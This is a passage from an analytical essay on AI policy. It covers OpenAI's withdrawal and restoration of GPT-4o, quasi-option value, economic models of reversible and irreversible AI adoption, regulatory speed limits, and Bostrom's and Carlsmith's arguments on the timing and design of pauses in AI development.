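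In the first version, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the drop in releases to time that programmers spent getting around the ban, but they did not observe this directly. Both versions cover only the days around the start of the ban, so they can't show what a permanent ban would do.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI misjudged how users would react to losing older ChatGPT models in August 2025, but it was able to correct the mistake within days. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, previously the default for most users. Willison (2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*) describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint in a public question-and-answer session with OpenAI's staff. By 11 August the company had restored the model for paying customers, according to Ticong (2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription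 Cancellations*).

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal of GPT-4o "a miss" in an interview for *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025). He said the "level of attachment" to the model had surprised him, which suggests that he expected some objections but underestimated their strength. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

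*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, in which users demanded the return of GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, for example on a carefully tuned way of working, and about 27% described a relationship with the model, such as companionship. Roughly 6% described both. A company that compared GPT-4o with its replacement only on task performance would have missed the loss that came up most often. The sample includes only people who chose to post about the campaign, so it doesn't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

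Users also objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of posts. About 30% of the classifiable posts were about experiences with GPT-4o or about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Others discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether replacements were ready. The side effects of withdrawing a model therefore depend partly on details that a short description of the withdrawal would leave out.

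OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It could better predict the reaction this time. By then it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure measures how many people used the model each day but not how much losing it would hurt them. The model remained available to software developers through the API for the time being.

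OpenAI's first withdrawal of the model scores poorly on predictability and well on reversibility. OpenAI learned how attached its users were by taking the model away, and it could reverse the decision because it still had the model and controlled access to it.

### Many side effects from one measure

Removing a chatbot is simple compared with slowing AI development as a whole. A slowdown can change how much time remains before developers deploy critical systems (AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe). With extra time, researchers could make AI safer, governments could prepare, and people could gather evidence about the dangers.

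An intervention can also change the length of "crunch time", the period when AI systems are close to critical but developers have not yet deployed a critical one. A month of crunch time is probably more useful to safety researchers than a month several years earlier, because they can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

A pause can delay critical systems and still shorten crunch time, the final period before they arrive, when research is most useful. Suppose that critical systems would arrive in six years, with the last year as crunch time, and that a government halts large training runs for two years. Progress may be unusually fast afterwards because of overhang, the unused potential that builds up during the halt. Critical systems might then arrive in seven years instead of six, with six months of crunch time instead of a year.

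A slowdown also affects how willing and able developers are to accept the "alignment tax", the money, time or performance they give up to make a system safe. A developer well ahead of its rivals can accept this more easily than one in a close race. A slowdown that binds only the leading companies lets their rivals catch up, which leaves the leaders less time for safety. The order may stay the same if the slowdown binds everyone equally. A slowdown could also change the number of serious competitors and the countries they operate in.

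Each of these effects needs its own assessment, and whether it counts as a side effect depends on the purpose of the measure. If a government wants more time for safety research, the later arrival date is the intended result and the narrower lead is a side effect. The reverse might be true for a government that wants to help smaller companies compete.

### The accuracy of forecasts

There seems to be little published evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how accurately experts forecast the effects of AI policies. The closest studies test how well AI models forecast the effects of other kinds of interventions.

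In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models economists' pre-registered study plans and compared the models' forecasts with results released after the models' cut-off dates. The errors were small across a wide range of interventions, but a forecaster who simply predicted the average effect from the other papers of the same period would have a median error of only 0.082 standard deviations. Economic interventions also have many comparable cases, whereas a national ban on an AI model has very few.

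*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict what happens when a simulated company changes how it works. On average across runs, every model got the direction of each effect right, but models from all developers overstated the size of the same three effects. They predicted that an automated voice agent would raise repeat calls by about 0.5 percentage points, but the simulated rise was 0.1. Two of the weaker models also gave ranges that were too narrow, often containing only 11% to 50% of the simulated effects. A simulation is simpler than a real company, so these results are probably a better guide to the kinds of errors forecasters make than to how often they make them.

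AI policy simulators are designed for more modest purposes. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes a way to find policy options that deserve closer study before anyone pays for a randomised trial. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulates how governments, companies and citizens respond to a proposed AI rule, but its creators recommend it for exploring scenarios, not for prediction. They compared its recommendations with those of simulated experts in law, economics and other fields, who were also language models. These tools might help an assessor notice a side effect that was missing from the list, but their output is not a measurement of its size.

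Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same sources. The shared errors in *RehearsalBench* may have arisen because every model had read sales material that exaggerated the effects. Human experts can make the same kind of mistake. Genus and Stirling recount how the findings of the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s came to determine a safe exposure limit that was wrong.

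## Why should a hard-to-reverse option clear a higher bar?

People who act before they can predict the side effects usually learn more about them later, and that knowledge is more useful if they can still change course. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o, for example, but a developer can do little about a harmful side effect it discovers after publishing a model's weights. An irreversible act therefore gives up the value of being able to change course. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out this loss, but economists have known how to calculate it since the 1970s.

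### Quasi-option value

An irreversible act gives up quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when relevant information will arrive later. The idea goes back to two papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent if its environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. In the other, Claude Henry called the phenomenon the irreversibility effect.

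Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice about a tract of land. In each of two periods, the owner can develop or preserve it, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land would be worth developed and how much it would be worth preserved.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, gives payoffs for a forest that can be preserved or converted to farmland over two periods. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it in the first period and converting it in the second is worth 140 in either case. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that converting the forest immediately is worth 200.

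An owner who must decide today compares 200 for farmland with (320 + 60)/2 = 190 for preservation, and clears the forest. An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230. Waiting is now the best choice, although the payoffs are the same.

Write P for the value of leaving the forest standing in both periods, D for the value of clearing it in the second, and E for an expected value. Then:

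quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the example this is 230 − 190 = 40. It cannot be negative, because an owner who sees the answer before choosing can always make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher proves this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the larger of two uncertain amounts is at least as large as the larger of their averages. The proof does not assume that the owner dislikes risk, and in this example even an owner who cares only about averages should wait.

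The OECD prefers a slightly different definition, the amount by which waiting beats the best immediate commitment. That is 230 − 200 = 30 in the example. Both definitions lead to the same decision.

Quasi-option value depends on three conditions:

- **Uncertainty.** If the owner already knew that the standing forest was worth 190, there would be nothing to find out, and clearing it for 200 would be right.
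- **Irreversibility.** If the owner could turn farmland back into the same forest at no cost, clearing it now would not give up any later choice. The owner could take the extra 60 that farmland yields in the first period and still pick the better use in the second, for a total of 290.
- **Later learning.** If no information will arrive, waiting is worth only 190.

The information must also be able to change the decision. If the less valuable forest had been worth 150 instead of 60, the owner would have kept it in either case, so learning its value would have been worth nothing.

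Under the ordinary rule, immediate clearance in this example has to be worth more than 190, the value of a commitment to preserve the forest. Once waiting is possible, the bar rises to 230. An assessor who has already compared an irreversible act with waiting in this way should not also deduct a penalty for irreversibility, since that would count irreversibility twice.

This reasoning applies beyond forests. Fisher shows that the calculation is formally equivalent to one that investment theorists use for a firm deciding whether to build a factory now or wait to see whether prices rise. Cautious choices can also be hard to reverse. A government that spends heavily on a new inspection system cannot get the money back, and the climate keeps warming while governments study it.

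There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. In a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica cited by the OECD, it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It was much larger in a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, where the cost people attached to committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. That survey had only 158 respondents, and we can't infer much about AI from either result.

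### A two-period model of AI adoption

A company can release an AI model to 1% of its customers first, whereas the forest is either standing or cleared. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) warns that some conclusions about option value need to change when partial development is possible. Gans (2024) has a simple model that allows partial adoption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

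A planner, an imaginary regulator who decides for all of society, chooses an AI adoption rate from 0 to 1 in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability µ, AI is harmful and also causes damage d in each period. Since d is larger than b, the planner would abandon AI on learning that it was harmful. A payoff in the second period counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff in the first.

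The planner learns about harms by using the technology. If AI is harmful and the planner adopts it at rate x in the first period, the chance of noticing the harm before the second period is also x. The planner therefore learns nothing without adopting AI, and is certain to learn whether it is harmful by adopting it fully.

As an illustration, let b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.2. The expected payoff from full adoption in the first period is b − µd = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

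**Full reversible adoption.** The planner adopts AI everywhere, learns the truth, and keeps AI only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.8. The total is

(b − µd) + δ(1 − µ)b = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92

**Full irreversible adoption.** The planner learns the truth but can't act on it, so the second period has the same expected payoff as the first:

(1 + δ)(b − µd) = 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.38

The difference between the two is 0.54. This equals δµ(d − b), the expected loss in the second period from being stuck with harmful AI.

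**Partial irreversible adoption.** The planner adopts AI at rate x in the first period. If harm appears, the rate stays at x because nobody can reduce it. If no harm appears, the planner expands to full adoption. The total is

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x) = 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x²

The term x(1 − x) represents the value of learning. When x is close to 0, the planner is unlikely to notice any harm. When x is close to 1, the planner will notice it but has hardly any adoption left to prevent. The best rate is 0.74/1.08, or about 0.69, which gives a total of 0.43.

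**Waiting while the truth emerges at no cost.** Now suppose that the planner learns by waiting, which means finding out as time passes without using the technology more. The planner adopts nothing in the first period, learns the truth, and then adopts AI if it is harmless:

δ(1 − µ)b = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

If the planner waited and learned nothing, adopting AI in the second period would be worth only δ(b − µd) = 0.18. The difference, 0.54, is the quasi-option value.

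The same formulas apply to a more worrying technology, with µ = 0.3. Its expected payoff from the first period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

| | µ = 0.2 | µ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversible adoption | 0.92 | −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43 |
| Waiting one period, with free learning | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Best partial irreversible adoption | 0.43 (at a rate of 0.69) | −0.07 (at a rate of 0.38) |
| Full irreversible adoption | 0.38 | 1.9 × −0.2 = −0.38 |
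| Never adopting | 0 | 0 |

At µ = 0.3, the planner should not begin an irreversible rollout at any scale, since even the best one is worth less than never adopting AI. A reversible trial is still worthwhile. It loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it has a 70% chance of showing that AI is safe to keep.

The trial beats free waiting at µ = 0.2 but not at µ = 0.3. Its advantage over free waiting is always b − µd, the expected payoff during the trial. If that is positive, the planner has no reason to put off a reversible trial. If it is negative, the trial gains information at an expected loss, and the planner should run it only if waiting would not reveal the same thing with a smaller loss.

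### How much higher is the bar?

The model also shows how probable harm can be before immediate full adoption stops being the best choice. With learning by doing, reversible adoption is worthwhile as long as (b − µd) + δ(1 − µ)b is positive, which means

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

Irreversible adoption should be complete from the start only if

µ < b / (d + δ(d − b)) = 1/6.7 ≈ 0.15

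Above 0.15, partial adoption does better. The threshold is also 0.15 if the alternative is to wait and learn without any loss. With these numbers, a planner can accept a 39% chance of harm in a rollout they can undo, but only a 15% chance in one they can't.

These figures differ in two places from the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft by Gans. The draft prints d − δb in the denominator of the first threshold, which would raise it to 0.61, but the payoff in the draft's own proof leads to a plus sign. Its printed formula for the best partial adoption rate gives 0.94, but maximising the payoff directly gives 0.69. The general conclusion does not depend on either formula. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), the version published in a journal, still concludes in its abstract that learning by doing generally favours faster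 adoption, and more strongly so when adoption is potentially reversible.

Better defences lower the bar for irreversible acts. If society could cut the damage from 4 to 3, the second threshold would rise from 0.15 to 0.21. Immediate irreversible adoption at µ = 0.2 would then be worth 0.76, slightly more than waiting. Gans discusses several such investments, including cybersecurity, tools against misinformation, and social security for people who lose their jobs. He also wants governments to fund alternative ways of building AI, because evidence of harm does little to help a regulator if there is no safer design to switch to.

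A decision-maker can also pay to make an option reversible. At µ = 0.2, making an irreversible rollout reversible raises its value from 0.43 to 0.92, so it would be worth paying up to 0.49 for the change. A company that replaces employees with an AI system, for example, might keep enough of them to be able to resume the work.

The model often overstates the value of reversibility because it assumes that all harm ends when the planner abandons AI. It therefore doesn't distinguish withdrawing AI from repairing its effects. Suppose instead that damage from the first period recurs in the second even after withdrawal, as it might if criminals had used the AI to steal data. This would reduce the value of the trial by a further δµd. At µ = 0.2 the trial would be worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, below the 0.72 from free waiting, and at µ = 0.3 it would be worth −0.65. If people can revoke a measure but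 not undo its effects, the measure should therefore face a higher bar than the model suggests.

### What a pause can teach

The assumption that we can learn about AI's potential harms simply by waiting is generous, and much of the case for a pause depends on whether it is realistic. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's work, describes the case for a pause as "a case for learning about those harms during the pause".

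Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and gives it a quality λ, the probability that researchers will detect a harm if it exists. In the example above, λ was 1. For a lower λ, and with µ = 0.2, waiting one period before an irreversible rollout is worth

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6λ)

The value of pausing exceeds 0.38, the value of full irreversible adoption now, only if researchers have more than about a 0.37 chance (λ) of detecting a real harm during the pause. Pausing matches partial adoption when λ is about 0.47. With a one-in-four chance of detection, pausing would be worse than both.

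Laboratory tests work well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave much the same outside the laboratory. Gans thinks they work less well when a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. A chatbot, for instance, might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them later by giving each one personal tuition, and a short test would detect only the first effect. He has similar doubts about testing a social media algorithm, which may be harmless in the short term but have harmful broader effects on behaviour.

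His argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities. A developer can test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws without releasing it to the public, as OpenAI did before it restricted Astra. Such a test shows what the model can do, but not how many people would misuse it. An assessor should therefore ask, for each important side effect, whether anyone could discover it without wide use of the technology, and how soon.

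In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. Under their assumptions, this rule achieves the best outcome for society. A tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers have different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommends small-scale experiments over a pause.

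Learning by doing doesn't always favour faster adoption, even in Gans's own model. If adoption is irreversible and µ = 0.2, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere at once, since the expected payoff is positive. The prospect of learning lowers the best initial rate to 0.69. But it can also lead a mildly pessimistic planner to adopt sooner. Without learning, nobody should adopt AI when µ is above b/d = 0.25, whereas a planner who can learn by doing should begin a partial rollout as long as µ is below about 0.29. With these numbers, the argument for using an irreversible technology in order to learn about it applies only in the narrow range between those two values.

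### Learning from time alone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that people learn about a new technology's risks just by waiting, without having to use it. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back.

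Disasters arrive at random, at a rate λ per year if one is coming at all. (This λ is different from Gans's.) Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the initial odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, then after t years they are

0.25 × e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.05, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. It falls at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity, but consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many potential misuses before adoption is widespread.

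A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain in current output exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > µλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (k − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. After a disaster, the damage is k times the sector's output with the new technology. The first term in the brackets is the old output that a sector gives up forever if it can't switch back, and the second is the continuing net damage.

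In the numerical example, g_O is 2%, ρ is 4%, η is one half, and k ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. The two technologies start out equally good. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption is slow at first and accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

A better technology should spread more slowly only when the damage from misuse exceeds its benefits. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing for as long as a sector is trapped. For the most dangerous sectors, where k is 5, the condition can't hold until the probability µ is below (ρ − g_N)/(4λη). This threshold is 14% when the new technology grows at 2.6%, and µ takes about 9 quiet years to fall below it. When the technology grows at 3.8%, the threshold is 2%,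 which takes about 50 quiet years. Where the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to actual AI policy because they come from a model in which the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from it at first. In the 2.6% case, the condition implies that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years. But if the new technology were more than 25% better from the start, the safest sectors should adopt it immediately, despite the 20% chance of a disaster. The most dangerous sectors should still wait, however much better it was. The difference between sectors is probably the more useful result, since it suggests setting a separate bar for each use of AI.

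Private firms tend to adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate for every sector can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date can correct it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, provided that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

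Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people find out about harm, not about the logic of irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might produce information, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors, but also that early adoption might increase the risks.

### A speed limit on AI

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. According to the paper, a regulator can set a sensible policy without knowing which kind of learning matters more. The two kinds can affect each other. For example, some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, and new evidence may change what earlier evidence seemed to mean.

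The model assumes that the technology is either good or bad for society, and that its benefit or harm increases with its scale. It also assumes that the firm can scale the technology up or hold it steady but can never scale it down, and that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The last assumption is that the firm is more inclined to take risks than society is, because it either escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

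The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or outright limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome for society, across all the preferences and ways of learning that their assumptions allow the firm to have. An adaptive speed limit achieves this. It caps the technology's size at each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays under the cap, and may not exceed it.

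The regulator finds the right cap by working out how fast they would scale the technology themselves, using only what they know. The best irreversible rollout in Gans's model follows such a cap. At µ = 0.2, the cap would be 69% in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 69% if it had.

The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit does at least that well on average. The firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and a firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only when that also benefits society.

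Suppose the firm in Gans's example bears only half of any damage. Without a cap on adoption speed, it would adopt AI everywhere at once, which is worth 0.38 to society. The cap raises this to 0.43. Now suppose the firm secretly knows whether AI is harmful, so it deploys only harmless AI. With the cap, society gets 0.8 × (0.69 + 0.9), or about 1.27, which is far more than the guaranteed 0.43 but less than the 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 it would get without the cap. The cap protects society from an ignorant firm but delays a well-informed one, so a regulator with good reason to trust the firm's knowledge could do better with a looser rule.

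Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. With any other policy that offers the guarantee, the regulator would eventually have a reason to abandon it, and a firm that expects the regulator to give way may change its behaviour now to bring that about.

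The model assumes that a firm never gains from scaling up a technology it knows to be bad for society, but the social media platforms that Acemoglu and Lensman describe might. A firm that profits whether the technology is good or bad would probably scale up to the cap, and society would still get the guaranteed amount. The guarantee could fail if a firm held back good technology and pushed ahead with bad technology.

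The model also has only one firm, so it does not show what happens when a speed limit binds one developer but not its foreign rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not say where the limit should be, who should set it, or how anyone would monitor and enforce it. To set the limit, a regulator would need to estimate how likely serious harm is, how large it would be, and how quickly evidence of it would appear. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about such quantities as huge.

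## When does the preference for reversible options mislead?

Holding back is sometimes impossible to correct later, although Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, like most arguments for keeping options open, rests on the assumption that a regulator can correct it. Delay can also do more harm than it prevents, produce no new information, weaken a promise, or preserve a power that nobody later uses.

### Inaction can be irreversible too

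Whether an act looks reversible depends on the baseline, the course of events the assessor compares it with. If a legislature votes down a rule on open weights, the law stays the same and the legislature can vote again next year. But developers may publish weights in the meantime, and no later vote can recall them. A ranking therefore needs to score the reversibility of doing nothing, too.

People can use the argument for reversibility for opposite purposes because they can choose the baseline. Rinehart (2025) uses it to defend not passing AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that a regulator who has not yet acted holds a similar option, and that the value of a new rule should include its effect on this flexibility. He adds that existing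 law covers AI in the meantime, since the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers such as product recall.

Advocates of restraint apply the same reasoning to building advanced AI. They argue that if it will change the world permanently, and researchers are still learning about it, society should put off building it to keep the choice open.

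Both arguments recommend waiting, but while a legislature waits, developers carry on. Suppose that a legislature can pass a strict AI law now or wait a year, after which it will know whether a type of AI is dangerous. The probability of danger is p. If the law passes and the AI is harmless, there is a chance s that repeal fails, and a permanent useless law costs C. If the legislature waits and the AI is dangerous, there is a chance q that it does lasting damage H before any law can stop it. Leaving aside what happens in the first year, passing the law now is better when

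pqH > (1 − p)sC

Suppose p is 10%, H is 100, C is 10, and q and s are both 50%. The left side is 5 and the right side is 4.5, so the legislature should act. If the chance of a failed repeal is 60% instead of 50%, the right side rises to 5.4 and the legislature should wait. Rinehart's argument depends on s and the argument for restraint depends on q, but neither can succeed without estimates of both.

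There is some evidence that s is high. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect, and gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. If the bill had become law, updating the threshold would have required another bill.

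A law against regulation can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably have left such a moratorium in place. By Rinehart's own reasoning this is a drawback, because the states would have lost their option to act later.

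### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

The best reply to the baseline problem is to look for measures that keep both choices open. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later.

The proposal rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Some government oversight of a technology with such military importance is inevitable. The institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build.

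Winter and Bullock recommend that developers of the most advanced models report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts. The law should protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. Governments should test models, hire more technical experts and help companies protect model weights from theft. Agencies should decide which models the rules cover, because they can update definitions faster than legislatures can. Some rules could also take effect only after a specified event.

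The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these preparations. They hold that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending on a measure many times over, but that depends on how large the benefit is. The argument also doesn't help in choosing between two measures that need the same scarce experts.

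*Radical Optionality* claims that the burden on companies and innovation would be negligible. This claim matters more for a ranking because it implies that the preparations have almost no side effects. The Institute was more cautious in its announcement, which says only that such policies would impose no "significant" costs on innovation.

The claim that the effect on innovation would be negligible seems right for reporting but too strong for the package as a whole. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government roughly one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. But Winter and Bullock acknowledge that publication can expose trade secrets, that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that whistleblower laws can lead to frivolous lawsuits. They expect good design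 to keep these problems small but do not measure them. Security may be the most expensive measure, judging by the cost and delays that OpenAI reported. Even so, the package would slow innovation far less than a pause would.

A government with new powers may also use them too early, and Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise otherwise. He and Winter rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, and they left broader emergency powers out of their proposal because of the risk of abuse. They think the US Department of War appears to have already misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Giving a government more options can leave companies and citizens with fewer, so an assessor should say whose options a measure preserves.

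### Brakes that might never come off

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants society to be able to slow AI development as well as regulate it. In some realistic scenarios, AI advances too quickly for safety research to keep up, and a society that could not slow it down would lose control of its AI systems, perhaps fatally. Carlsmith therefore supports "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to restrain development if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. Even someone who expects AI to be safe can support having this ability, because it does not commit anyone to using it.

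He thinks brakes are more feasible within a country than between countries. A national regulator could forbid a company from training its next model until a neutral third party had checked its safety case. An international body would struggle to do the same. If American developers had to show their technical secrets to inspectors, some of whom might work for China, the US government would expect those secrets to reach Chinese developers.

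A global pause on AI that could be enforced everywhere might be impossible to end. Some opponents of such a pause argue that any institution strong enough to enforce it could turn into a permanent tyranny. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, and he describes two ways this could happen without anyone intending it. Leaders may decide "not today" when the pause is due to end, then reason the same way at each new date. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting a few decades suits them, and by the time they would want to end the pause, younger successors with the same preference have replaced them.

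Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but not if one actor dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing. This creates a conflict between effectiveness and reversibility, because a pause that covers every actor is more effective but leaves no outsiders who could end it by catching up.

Carlsmith's answer is to plan in advance how a pause will end. An agreement can include a sunset clause, so it expires unless members renew it, and can divide oversight among several independent bodies. He also prefers a series of stages, each with its own conditions for going ahead, to a single long pause. These features make a pause easier to end, but leaders who keep deciding not to end it yet could also keep renewing the agreement.

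### The losses from delay

Lifting a pause on AI development does not bring back the people who died while it lasted. Bostrom points out that roughly 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in almost every kind of thinking, might have saved many of them. He compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person can safely decline to play.

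His simplest model considers only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With a safe superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching the AI kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

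(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. In practice, developers could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk of an immediate launch and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

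t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

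At an initial risk of 50%, waiting is not worthwhile if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Very fast progress also shortens the delay, since the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the rate of progress is between these extremes, or when the initial risk of death is close to 100%.

In Bostrom's later models, the best delay is usually longer if people care less about benefits in the distant future, but the prospect of a much better life after the launch shortens it. The timing of a pause matters more than either factor. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the end of the crunch time described earlier, once developers have built the system they intend to launch and researchers can use it to help them. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until such a system exists and then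 pausing for months or a few years.

Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it achieved nothing, they may refuse a later pause when it would do more good.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not imply any particular policy. Their main limitation is that they leave out future generations. In a preface to an online version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse the timing from a perspective that includes them too, but set this aside because the paper was already long.

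Including future generations lengthens the best delay. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove this risk, and that the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of reaching that point. Bostrom's formula still applies, with m₀ = 0.001 and m₁ = 0. If the initial AI risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4. This is probably too long, because safety research would have to keep reducing the risk at that rate for decades, and researchers usually solve the easier problems first.

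Whether delaying AI reduces the total risk to humanity depends on how AI risk compares with other risks, such as engineered pandemics, which a superintelligence might help prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the others, and to increase it if AI risk is relatively low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same considerations and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

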